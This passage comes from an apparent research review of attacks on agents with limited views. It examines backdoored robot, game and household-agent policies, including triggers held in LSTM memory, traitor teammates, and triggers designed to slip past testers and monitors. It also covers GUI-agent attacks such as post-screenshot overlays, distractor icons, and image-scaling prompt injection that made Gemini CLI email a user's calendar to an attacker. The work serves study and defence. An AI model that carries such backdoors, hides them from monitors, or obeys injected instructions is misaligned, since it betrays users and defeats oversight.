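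Other attacks need more than the sight of an object. *FlowHijack* (2026) proposes triggers such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, so the camera has to show the state of the object too. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), one backdoor requires both a faint pattern in the camera images and a particular starting pose of the robot. Its training teaches the robot to behave normally when only one of the two is present. If a test episode has a 1 per cent chance of including each condition, independently of the other, it has a 0.01 per cent chance of including both, and 100 episodes will miss the combination 99 per cent of the time. (The pattern has to be added to the camera frames, so this attacker needs access to the sensor data.)

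### A patch on the floor

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant test of a trigger for a moving robot. The test used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot's policy receives an 84×84-pixel camera image and 36 LiDAR distances from all around the robot.

The paper uses "partial observability" to mean that the attacker controls only part of the observation. For example, a printed patch on the floor changes the camera image but not the LiDAR readings, which vary from one drive to the next. The term usually refers to what the agent can observe. A robot could have complete information and still face an attacker who can change only some of it.

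The researchers trained the backdoor in simulation with many different patches, which a generator network produced. They then printed one patch, put it on the floor along the robot's route, and counted how often the robot performed the attacker's chosen movement, such as a turn or a stop, after seeing it. They compared the result with three earlier backdoor methods:

| Backdoor | Reached the goal, no patch | Attack success, with patch |
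|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | Not reported |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% |

With a second training algorithm, the new method reached 76.3 per cent and the earlier ones between 11.9 and 46.5. The order of the methods hardly changed, so the result is less likely to be luck. But Huang and colleagues do not give the number of trials. With 20 trials per method, the gap between 57.0 and 83.5 per cent would be slightly less than two standard errors and could still be chance. With 50 trials, it would be about three standard errors.

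The researchers measured all of these rates with the patch already placed in the camera's view, so the rates don't include the chance that a robot on its own route would never encounter it. In training, the patch was always in the same place near the bottom of the image. The robot's movement may help the attacker, because a patch on the floor moves down the image and grows as the robot approaches. At its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, the robot takes about 4.5 seconds to travel one metre, and the camera captures roughly 100 frames in that time. One of those frames may trigger even a backdoor that reacts to the patch in only a few positions.

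The table also lacks a test of the patch on a clean robot. The patch might have some effect without a backdoor, because the generator learned to produce patterns that push the policy towards the attacker's movement, much like an optimized adversarial patch. One of the target movements is driving straight ahead, which a clean robot often does anyway. The clean robots in Randomized LavaWorld show how high such a baseline can be.

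### Whether varied patches make the attack steadier

Huang and colleagues argue that training with varied patches makes the attack less sensitive to the LiDAR readings. They write this as

$$\operatorname{Var}_{s}\left[L_{\text{sto}}\right] \le \operatorname{Var}_{s}\left[L_{\text{det}}\right]$$

where $s$ is the LiDAR reading and $L$ is the loss, which measures how far the robot's action is from the one the attacker wants. The left side is for randomly varied patches and the right side for a single fixed patch.

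They present the inequality as intuition and do not derive it, and it is not true in general. In their definitions, both losses are already averages over all LiDAR readings, so each is a single number with no variance. The inequality makes more sense if $L$ stands for the loss at each separate reading, but then it is easy to find a counterexample. Suppose there are two equally likely readings and two patches:

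| Patch | Loss at reading 1 | Loss at reading 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A or B at random, average loss | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |

The random choice has a higher variance than patch A alone. For a fixed policy, though, the variance of the averaged loss is never higher than the average variance of the separate patches, which is 0.125 here. Mixing patches therefore keeps an attacker from relying entirely on a bad patch, but it can be worse than using a good one. Low variance also doesn't mean that the attack works, since a patch that always fails equally badly has a variance of zero.

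The experiments are better evidence than the inequality. When the researchers replaced the generator with one fixed patch, the success rate fell from 83.5 to 43.4 per cent. But this change removed both the optimized patterns and the variety, and either could explain the drop. Training with a single optimized patch would separate the two effects. Success also fell to 56.7 per cent without random changes to the patch's appearance, such as brightness and size, and to 51.6 per cent when the researchers chose the poisoned moments in training at random instead of for their influence on learning. None of these tests deliberately varied the LiDAR readings, and the researchers didn't test a camera-only robot to see whether the LiDAR gave any protection.

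### Triggers that teammates have to notice

Another agent's behaviour can also serve as a trigger. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) showed in *BACKDOORL* that one player in a two-player game could activate the other's backdoor through its own actions, without directly changing the other player's observations. This is less reliable in a team because each agent may see only its own surroundings, so the trigger action may happen where no other agent can see it.

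*Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attacker trains a team on a customer's behalf and can alter its rewards and actions, but not what the agents observe. One member of the team is a traitor. After deployment, it cooperates until it receives an outside signal, and then it may begin to use trigger actions. If the traitor didn't wait for a signal, the team would also fail in the customer's tests, and the customer would not deploy it.

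The traitor could repeat the trigger action until somebody sees it, but that makes detection more likely. If each action has a probability $v$ of being seen, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $m$ actions is seen is

$$1-(1-v)^m$$

With $v = 0.2$, ten actions give a probability of 89 per cent. If the traitor acts only when $v$ is 0.8, two actions give 96 per cent.

Chen and colleagues train the traitor to find such moments. They use two networks to measure how unusual each teammate's observation is. One network is fixed, and the other learns to copy its output during normal episodes. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar observations, so the difference between the two outputs indicates how much the trigger action has changed what a teammate observes. The traitor receives a reward for large differences and a penalty for every trigger action. According to the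 paper, a few actions were enough to make the team fail.

*Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026), by the same researchers, also studies defences. Defence is harder because a teammate doesn't always need to see the traitor act. The action may change the environment, and the teammate may come across the consequences several steps later. A log of which agents had the traitor in view would miss such cases, so the defender would have to compare the teammates' observations with those from normal episodes.

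## Backdoor triggers that keep working after they leave view

The memory that helps an agent with a limited view can also record that the agent has seen a trigger. The attacker then needs to show the trigger only once, perhaps for a single frame, and the agent may misbehave much later in a place that looks ordinary.

One bit of memory is enough. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the trigger is in view at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The memory $m$ starts at 0 and follows the rule

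$$m_t = \max(m_{t-1},\, z_t)$$

so it becomes 1 when the trigger appears and stays 1. The agent follows its normal policy while $m = 0$ and the attacker's policy once $m = 1$. Suppose a robot drives down the same corridor twice, and on the second run there is a red square on the wall:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Action at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, view | Corridor | Plain wall | Corridor | Fork | Left |
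| First run, $m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Second run, view | Corridor | Red square | Corridor | Fork | Right |
| Second run, $m$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The robot sees an identical view of the fork on both runs but turns left on one and right on the other, which a policy without memory couldn't do.

### A patch that appears for one step

In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) built such a backdoor into a recurrent policy. Their agent starts at the bottom of a grid with randomly placed holes. It sees only the 3×3 block of cells around itself, about 3 per cent of each 17×17 training grid. The user wants the agent to go to the top-right corner, while the attacker wants it to go to the top-left.

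Some training episodes were normal. In others, a trigger appeared at a random step, and from then on the agent was rewarded for reaching the attacker's destination. The researchers then ran the trained agent twice on the same grid. In the first run, there was no trigger, and the agent went to the top right. In the second, the trigger, a coloured patch, appeared in the agent's view at step 12 only, and it turned and went to the top left.

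They compared this agent with a clean one of the same design, running 1,000 trials for each type of grid. Success means reaching the user's destination without the trigger and the attacker's destination with it. Some of the success rates, in per cent, were:

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
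| 11×11 | 11 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 90.6 |
| 19×19 | 19 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| 23×23 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 23×23 | 23 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| 27×27 | 27 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

On the empty 23×23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's destination every time, although no trigger had appeared. Yang and colleagues call this an unintentional trigger, meaning a sequence of ordinary observations that activates the backdoor. Because the empty grid is the same in every trial, the result reflects one walk repeated 1,000 times rather than 1,000 different walks.

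The 27×27 grids provide stronger evidence of the same problem. The agent failed in about a fifth of the trials without a trigger but almost never with one, so it was able to avoid the holes. In most of the failures, it probably went to the wrong corner. A tester who tried grids larger than those in training could have noticed that something was wrong.

The evidence on network size is limited. Yang and colleagues report that agents learned the backdoor in most of the network configurations they tried, and that backdoored agents took longer to train but eventually performed about as well as clean ones. Their detailed comparison covers only two agents, both with 64 memory units in the first layer and 32 in the second.

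### How the network stores the trigger

The policy used long short-term memory (LSTM) units. Each unit has a cell value $c$, which it updates at every step:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is a candidate for new content, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it to add, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value to keep. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from its current input and its previous output.

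If the forget gate $f$ is constant and the unit adds nothing new, a fraction $f^n$ of the stored value remains after $n$ steps. After 100 steps, that is 37 per cent for $f = 0.99$ and 90 per cent for $f = 0.999$. A trained network can therefore approximate the one-bit memory by keeping $f$ close to 1 or by repeatedly refreshing the value.

To see whether this happened, Yang and colleagues ran both agents 350 times with a trigger at step 12 and 350 times without one. Some units did not respond to the trigger, and others responded briefly and then returned to normal. In the backdoored agent only, a few units stayed changed for a long time. When the researchers altered the values of these units by hand, the agent switched from one destination to the other but still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that the units stored the agent's goal.

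The same units explain the failure on the empty grid. Between steps 23 and 30, their values left the normal range as if the agent had seen the trigger. In another case, the values dropped back at about step 20, and a triggered agent returned to its normal goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the gates malfunction in unfamiliar surroundings, for example when a forget gate suddenly falls and erases the stored value.

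### Coloured walls in a corridor

Ashcraft and colleagues also use Colorful Memory, a version of Minigrid's Memory task in which the object to match is a green key or a green ball. The wall squares have random colours in every episode, and a particular colour pattern is the trigger. An agent that sees the trigger is supposed to choose the wrong object.

The main trigger consists of nine squares at the far end of the corridor. With six possible colours per square, there are

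$$6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$$

possible patterns, so testers are very unlikely to come across the right one by chance. A second trigger uses three squares in the starting room and has only $6^3 = 216$ patterns. If the colours are random, 100 test episodes have a 37 per cent chance of including that pattern at least once, but the tester might dismiss a single wrong choice as an ordinary mistake.

At first, the backdoored agents often chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, especially if the wall pattern resembled it, which is another case of trigger leakage. There are 45 patterns that differ from the nine-square trigger in one square and 900 that differ in two. An agent that reacted to all of them as well as to the exact trigger would misbehave in about one episode in 10,700 instead of one in ten million. If it also reacted to the 10,500 patterns that differ in three squares, it would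 misbehave in about one in 880. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced the false activations by training the agents to behave normally in corridors whose colours were close to the trigger.

The researchers' final comparison used 24 clean and 24 backdoored agents with recurrent networks of two sizes. Without the trigger, every agent always chose the right object. With it, the backdoored agents always chose the wrong object, while the clean ones rarely did. The researchers had selected only agents with a 100 per cent success rate, so these results show what is possible, not how often training succeeds. In a larger set of runs with a threshold of 95 per cent, 242 of 360 backdoored agents learned to respond to the trigger.

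Only the trigger in the starting room needs a lasting effect, because the nine squares at the end are in view around the time of the choice. Eight of the 24 selected agents used the room trigger alone, and all eight succeeded. But these agents may not have remembered the trigger itself. The object and the trigger are both visible at the start, so the agent could work out at once which object to choose and remember only "key" or "ball". A clean agent has to remember the same thing, so if the backdoored agents did this, their memory would look normal by the time they reached the corridor. Ashcraft and colleagues did not examine what their agents stored.

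### An opponent that stands still

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang and colleagues used four simulated games in which two robots race, block each other or wrestle. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a while.

The researchers first wrote a program that played to win until its opponent showed the trigger, a pause, and then played to lose. It recorded the trigger in an explicit one-bit memory, which anyone who inspected the program would find. They therefore trained an LSTM policy to imitate the program's behaviour without access to that bit. To imitate it well, the policy had to recognize the pause and remember it.

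Wang and colleagues expected this memory to fade, so they designed the losing behaviour to work quickly. In a race between two-legged robots, a robot trained to lose did so in 54 steps on average, while one that did nothing took 110 steps to lose. If the memory kept 99 per cent of the signal at each step, 58 per cent would remain after 54 steps, compared with 33 per cent after 110.

The table below shows the percentage of games the backdoored robots won in a separate test of how long the pause had to be. The first column is from the main experiment.

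| Game | No pause | 5-step pause | 30-step pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robots | 49.9 | 40.9 | 16.5 |
| Race, two-legged robots | 47.1 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Blocking | 49.9 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Sumo | 28.1 | 15.9 | 10.0 |

The results for the 5-step pause are the best evidence of a lasting effect. Most of the victims' games lasted 60 to 70 steps, so a 30-step pause could fill nearly half of a game, leaving the victim less to remember.

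In the main experiment, the trigger reduced the two-legged racer's wins from 47.1 to 9.9 per cent, but the racer's losses also fell, from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent, because most of the races became ties. The attacker therefore won fewer races too. Another limitation is that the clean baseline used two normal robots, so it doesn't show how a clean robot would react to an opponent that pauses.

### A plan that continues after the knife is out of view

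The household agent in *BEAT* uses a vision-language model. At each step the model receives the user's instruction, the current camera image and a written history of earlier actions and their results, but no earlier images. After the knife comes into view, the agent follows the attacker's plan. Successful runs took nine steps on average. When the knife is no longer in the image, the agent has to rely on the text, such as a record that it picked up the knife or a note of what it is holding.

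The researchers tested two open models in two household simulators, with a knife as the trigger in OmniGibson and a vase in ALFRED. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's task. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model and simulator | Normal tasks, clean model | Normal tasks, backdoored model | Attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, OmniGibson | 17 | 18 | 77.9 |
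| Qwen2-VL, ALFRED | 32 | 34 | 59.2 |
| InternVL3, OmniGibson | 19 | 23 | 74.1 |
| InternVL3, ALFRED | 24 | 26 | 80.8 |

*BEAT* presents the slightly higher scores on normal tasks as an advantage of its training method, but each score is based on 100 test cases, so differences of one to four points could easily be chance. The agents did much better at the attacker's task than at normal ones, probably because they had practised one fixed plan many times. If an agent fails most of its normal tasks, its owner has less reason to be suspicious of another failure.

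As in Colorful Memory, the first stage of training produced many false activations, in 7 to 81 per cent of the tests without the trigger, depending on the model and simulator. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of images with the same written history, one with the trigger object and one without. After this, none of the four sets of 100 tests had any false activations.

In OmniGibson, some attacks failed even after the backdoor activated, because the robot remembered the plan but could not recover from a failed movement or grasp. In ALFRED, most failures happened because the backdoor did not activate, for example when the vase was small or partly hidden. All tests were in simulation, and the OmniGibson images had boxes drawn around relevant objects, which made the knife easier to recognize.

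### A backdoor that only stops the robot

A backdoor doesn't need memory if a single action achieves the attacker's goal. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, trained agents that follow written directions through a house and stop when they see a certain yoga ball, painting or door. Stopping ends the task, so the agent never has to act on a trigger that has left its view.

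The agents stopped every time with each of the three objects, but the researchers had steered them along routes that passed the trigger. The test sets contained 52 to 117 routes with instructions. People wrote the instructions for only 12 to 27 of these, and ChatGPT produced the rest by paraphrasing. Changing the hue, brightness, contrast or saturation of the images did not prevent the attack with the yoga ball.

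The yoga ball is in view when the robot stops, so an investigator would have a fairly easy starting point. But in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the patch disappeared after step 12, many steps before the robot reached the wrong corner.

### Tracing a failure to an earlier frame

An agent can fail after the trigger has left its view, so highlighting the pixels that influenced its last decision would not reveal the cause. An investigator needs a log that goes back far enough to include the trigger, and ideally the contents of the agent's memory at each step.

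An investigator can run the policy on the final frame with a blank memory. If the action changes, the agent's memory contributed to it. The investigator can then replay the log from different starting points, each time with a blank memory. For a simple one-bit backdoor, the failure recurs unless the replay starts after the trigger, so a binary search could narrow a log of 1,000 frames to a single frame in about ten replays.

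None of these studies tried this method, and it could mislead. An agent in Colorful Memory that loses its memory at the end of the corridor no longer knows which object to match, so its choice may change for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. On Yang and colleagues' empty grid, the cause was a sequence of ordinary views rather than a single frame. They also point out that an attacker could add a second trigger that switches the backdoor off, in which case the agent's memory might look normal again by the time anyone checks it.

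A backdoor can also rely on the attacker's memory instead of the agent's. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent without memory whose attacker uses past observations to decide when to disturb the environment. Blanking the agent's memory would not reveal such an attack.

An investigator can read the history that the household agent in *BEAT* relies on. The backdoored models' written reasoning also revealed the backdoor, with sentences such as "I see a knife in the environment, which satisfies the KNIFE law". The researchers used such statements to count false activations. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would have good reason to train the model not to write them.

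### Tests of detection and removal

Yang and colleagues propose, but did not test, monitoring a recurrent policy's internal values during use and resetting them if they become abnormal. They expect that some clean agents will also need units that stay changed for a long time, for instance to complete a long detour. A clean agent in Colorful Memory has to keep a lasting record of the key or the ball, so a monitor that flagged every lasting change would raise constant false alarms.

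*BEAT* tested a detector that automatically sorted the model's internal values at each action into two groups, one of which was meant to contain the malicious actions. It flagged 45 per cent of the malicious actions and 35 per cent of the normal ones. If 100 out of 10,000 actions were malicious, it would flag 45 of them along with 3,465 normal ones, so only about 1 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

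They also added an instruction not to take harmful actions, and the attack success rate against Qwen2-VL in OmniGibson fell from 77.9 to 64.7 per cent. But in another test with the same model and simulator, rewording the original instructions without changing their meaning lowered the rate to 65.9 per cent. The safety instruction may therefore have helped only because it changed the wording the model had been trained with.

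Further training on normal behaviour had very different effects on two of the backdoors. Wang and colleagues trained their robots on 1,000 normal games and then tested them against the trigger again. The percentages of games won were:

| Game | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robots | 23.8 | 39.0 |
| Race, two-legged robots | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Blocking | 17.0 | 23.8 |
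| Sumo | 10.9 | 22.5 |

The robots improved in three games but still won less often than they did without the trigger, and they got worse in the fourth. Training them for another 500 rounds changed the results by no more than about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survived because the trigger seldom appears in normal games, so the robots had little chance to unlearn their response to it.

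In *BEAT*, a small amount of further training on normal tasks reduced the attack success rate to zero. That backdoor may have been easier to overwrite because the researchers had added it to an existing model by training a small set of extra weights, but they didn't test this explanation. They warn that many users lack the computing power for the further training, which can require as much as fine-tuning a full vision-language model. They don't report the success rate on normal tasks afterwards, so it is unclear whether the agent remained as useful.

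## Agents that see a computer through screenshots

The household agent in *BEAT* chose each action from its latest camera image and a written history. Agents that operate a computer or phone work in much the same way, but use screenshots. The agent's software sends a screenshot to a vision-language model along with the user's task. The model outputs an action, such as a click 140 pixels from the left edge and 247 from the top. The software performs the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the cycle.

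The agent sees the computer through a screenshot, which leaves out anything the user would have to scroll to and is usually several seconds old by the time the agent clicks. The model may also receive a smaller copy that has lost fine detail.

### Targets that are off the screen

Suppose two shopping pages look identical on the first screen, but further down one says the order renews every month. An agent that clicks "Place Order" without scrolling can't tell them apart, which is another case of perceptual aliasing.

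Useful controls are often below the visible part of the page. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) describes a method that records whether a page can scroll, so that the agent doesn't assume a control is missing just because it is out of view.

*Chart the Invisible* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL, handle such cases as phone agents. The models received screenshots from 55 Android apps and had to choose the next action towards a particular target. The target was visible in 26 cases, and in the other 192 the agent had to swipe to reach it. The models chose correctly in 90.1 per cent of the visible cases but only 42.9 per cent of those that required a swipe. In 47.8 per cent of the swipe cases, they clicked on something visible instead. Horizontal swipes were harder than vertical ones, with 25.3 per cent correct compared with 57.4 per cent.

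The researchers then trained a model to draw numbered boxes around the parts of a screenshot that can scroll. Three agents attempted 18 tasks three times each, with and without the boxes. They completed the following percentages of runs:

| Agent's model | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74.1 | 88.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0 | 70.4 |

All three agents improved by 15 to 20 points, although 18 tasks is a small sample and the boxes added about 49 seconds to the average run. In a separate test on 99 recorded swipes, nine models chose to swipe 46.0 per cent of the time without boxes and 53.9 per cent with them. With boxes that people had drawn correctly by hand, the figure was 52.6 per cent, so the models still missed almost half of the swipes even when they had accurate information about where they could scroll.

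These failures occurred in ordinary apps. An attacker might exploit them by designing a page that shows a plausible button and puts the decisive information below it, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

### What can change before the click

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks for agents. The delay between the screenshot and the action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A person would probably notice a window appearing over a button during that time, but the agent clicks at the coordinates it has chosen, regardless of what is there by then.

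The attacker in these experiments can run a program on the same desktop with an ordinary user's rights, for example through a malicious app or browser extension, but can't alter the agent or its connection to the model. This is still a strong assumption, because a program with those rights can often read the user's files or produce its own clicks, so it may not need the agent.

The program changed the screen one second after each screenshot. In one attack, a window covered the whole screen. In another, a hidden window appeared over a "Place Order" button. In the third, an invisible element covered a web page and sent its order form to the attacker's address. The attacks succeeded in the following shares of 45 trials:

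| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen window | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible page element | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu also tested a banner in the corner and a warning dialog in the centre of the screen against Claude. Claude never clicked on either, but the dialog usually stopped it from continuing its task.

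The zero for Qwen3.6-plus does not show that the model is safer. Xu placed the hidden window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicked slightly lower, just outside the window. Xu expects that an attacker who moved the window would succeed almost every time, but did not test this.

Xu also treats the invisible element as a timing attack, but the delay doesn't seem essential to it. The element changes no pixels, so it should work equally well if it is already active when the agent takes the screenshot. A faster agent would be just as vulnerable, because the information it needs is in the page's code, not on the screen. With the two visible windows, however, a shorter delay would leave the attacker less time. All three models now have successors, which may respond at different speeds.

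### Looking again before clicking

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and cancels the action if the screen has changed too much. It makes three checks:

1. It compares the 160×160 pixels around the planned click in the two screenshots. It cancels the click if their similarity is below 0.92, where 1 means identical.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels have changed noticeably.
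3. It looks for new windows with words such as "security" or "warning" in their titles.

On a 1920×1080 screen, the first check covers only 1.2 per cent of the pixels, so it misses the banner in the corner. The banner changes 1.1 per cent of the screen's pixels, more than five times the limit for the second check. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, the first two checks blocked these numbers of trials out of 45:

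| Change after the screenshot | Check around the click | Whole-screen check |
|---|---|---|
| Corner banner | 0 | 45 |
| Central dialog | 0 | 45 |
| Full-screen window | 30 | 15 |
| Hidden window over the button | 45 | 0 |
| Invisible page element | 0 | 1 |

The third check blocked nothing that the other two missed. Together, the checks stopped the agent in all 180 trials with a visible change. But half of those trials used the banner or the dialog, which never captured a click even without the defence.

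The invisible element still got past the defence in 44 of 45 trials. The defence blocked it in the remaining trial only because an unrelated browser animation changed 0.4 per cent of the screen. Xu proposes adding a check of the page's code but leaves it to future work.

The defence raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. That is too few trials to show that false alarms are rare, because a defence that wrongly cancelled 10 per cent of clicks would have a 4 per cent chance of raising none.

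The animation that set off the whole-screen check also suggests that the true rate is above zero. If harmless changes cancelled one click in 45, a task with 30 clicks would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one interruption. On a 1920×1080 screen, the 0.2 per cent limit is the area of a square only 64 pixels wide, so a video or animated advertisement could easily exceed it.

The checks take less than a tenth of a second, which greatly shortens but doesn't eliminate the time in which a visible change can go unnoticed. Xu's attacker always acted one second after the first screenshot, so the trials do not show whether an attacker could use the remaining time.

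### Distractions in plain view

A second screenshot doesn't help if the misleading element was already in the first. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied such distractions by adding harmless icons to 885 screenshots. A vision-language model suggested what each icon should look like and where to put it. The icons could not hide the real target or look almost identical to it.

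The researchers tested 19 models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen2.5-VL, four sizes of Qwen3-VL, and 13 versions of specialist agents such as UI-TARS, GUI-Owl and OpenCUA. They gave each model up to 15 attempts per screenshot, adding more icons along the way, and counted the attack as successful if any click missed the target. The table gives the attack's success rates (%) for five of the models. The chosen icons are the ones the researchers developed against UI-TARS.

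| Model | Random icons in random places | Chosen icons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4 | 51.7 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.3 | 56.5 |

Claude clicked on an added icon in 15.3 per cent of the screenshots. This figure overstates the risk for a single click because the attacker had many chances. After the first three attempts, the success rate was 7.0 per cent.

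Position mattered, but less than the choice of icon. When Yang and colleagues kept the chosen icons but placed them at random, the attack's success rate fell from 33.0 to 27.4 per cent for UI-TARS and from 51.7 to 45.3 per cent for GUI-Owl. With a second set of icons, developed against GUI-Owl, the drops were about 8 and 9 points. Even in random places, the chosen icons worked far better than random ones. They did not repeat this comparison with Claude.

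The correct button stayed on the screen throughout, so the agents had the information they needed but were distracted. A larger observation window would not have helped.

The researchers tested single clicks on still images they had edited, and they told Claude to make its best guess when it was unsure. A deployed agent might instead ask for help, or notice from the next screenshot that it had clicked on the wrong thing. An attacker would also need a way to put the icons into a real page or app.

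### Detail lost when an image shrinks

Many services shrink large images before the model processes them. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured the effect on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer Claude models receive images with at most 2,576 pixels on the longer side, so a 1920×1080 screenshot arrives at full size, but a 3840×2160 one shrinks to two-thirds of its width. OpenAI's default setting keeps large images at full size but rejects the very largest, such as a 7680×4320 photograph.

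The agent's own software may shrink the screenshot first. Yang and colleagues, for example, reduced landscape screenshots to 1280×720 for Claude, following a published setup for OSWorld.

Vohra and Xu tested legibility with random five-character codes. Sonnet could read half of the codes when the capital letters were 4.2 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide, 6.5 pixels tall on one 4,096 pixels wide, and 12.0 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide. Most menu text on a single monitor should therefore be legible, but small print might not be.

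The researchers also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. They compared sending each photograph whole with sending an overview and up to nine overlapping tiles cut from it at the original resolution. Tiles raised Sonnet's accuracy from 72.4 to 83.5 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68.1 to 80.5. Shrinking was only part of the problem, since Sonnet gained 5.3 points from tiles even on photographs it had already received at full size.

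A model that has lost a detail may still answer confidently. On questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for the two Claude models. An agent that acts whenever its model is confident would therefore have less protection against these errors with Gemini. But the study used photographs and printed codes, so the figures may differ for screenshots.

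### Objects on the boundary between tiles

Cutting an image into tiles preserves detail but can split an object in two. Some models do this internally. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), InternVL resizes an image to fit a grid of up to 12 tiles, each 448×448 pixels. A 40-pixel icon placed at random in a four-by-three grid of these tiles crosses a boundary about one time in eight. These boundaries can run through the middle of the screen, unlike the padded border of an image.

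Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, found that splitting an image into a 2×2 grid of tiles without overlap cut through 9 to 19 per cent of the target objects. Overlapping the tiles by the width of one object prevents this. Suppose one tile covers pixels 0 to 1,000 and the next starts at 950. A 50-pixel object that extends past 1,000 must start after 950, so the second tile contains the whole object.

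The tiles must overlap, and each must also show the object at least as large as the whole image did, measured in the small patches that the model processes. Shi and colleagues prove that splitting an image this way does not lower the expected share of objects found, if larger objects and less content per image never make the model worse. They tested 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Splits that made objects smaller lowered the share found in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. The images were mainly drawings, floor plans, photographs and artificial test images, although the paper names screenshots as a use for its method.

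Shi and colleagues sent most tiles separately in their tests, but a model that makes its own tiles can combine them through attention, so an object that crosses a boundary is not necessarily lost. It is less clear how well this works. *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025) reports that a 2×2 split raised the score on illustrated science questions from 71.3 to 73.5 per cent, but every tiled version did worse than the untiled model on questions about text in images. The paper suggests that this may be because the text was scattered across different tiles. *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (2026) gives a clearer example of boundary errors, in which a detector often missed circuit-board defects on tile edges, but that detector is not a vision-language model.

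Vohra and Xu also cite research in which slightly resizing an image changed its tiling and turned right answers into wrong ones. An attacker might therefore try to place a control on a boundary between tiles, but none of these studies tested such an attack.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) presents images that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once a service has shrunk them. The simplest way to shrink an image keeps only one pixel from each group. At a quarter of the original width and height, 15 of every 16 pixels have no effect on the result, so the small image can look very different from the large one. Other methods mix neighbouring pixels but give some of them more weight, which makes a similar trick possible.

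Here the user has the blind spot, because they see only the original image and not the instructions that the model can read. In one demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, a command-line program that can use other services. The hidden text made the program email the user's calendar data to an attacker. Its settings let it use those services without asking for confirmation.

Trail of Bits also demonstrated the attack on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. The company does not report the model versions behind these products or the attack's success rates. It had to identify how each system shrinks images before the attack would work.

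It did not test an agent that takes its own screenshots. Such an agent might encounter a prepared image on a web page, but the browser could resize the image before the screenshot, and the agent's software could shrink the screenshot afterwards. Whether hidden text would survive both steps is an open question.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing the user exactly what the model receives. A preview is little use when an agent works unattended. The company considers it more important to prevent text in an image from triggering a sensitive action without the user's confirmation.

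## Memory, movement and extra sensors as remedies

A second screenshot just before a click can show something that wasn't in the first. A robot has more ways to get missing information. It can remember what it saw earlier, move its camera to see the scene from another side, and use other sensors to measure what a camera can't. A safety shield blocks actions that might be unsafe given what the agent doesn't know, but it adds no observations.

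### What memory can recover

An agent can use memory to tell apart two states that look the same only if it saw something different on the way to each. Memory therefore could not help at the fork between the two mazes.

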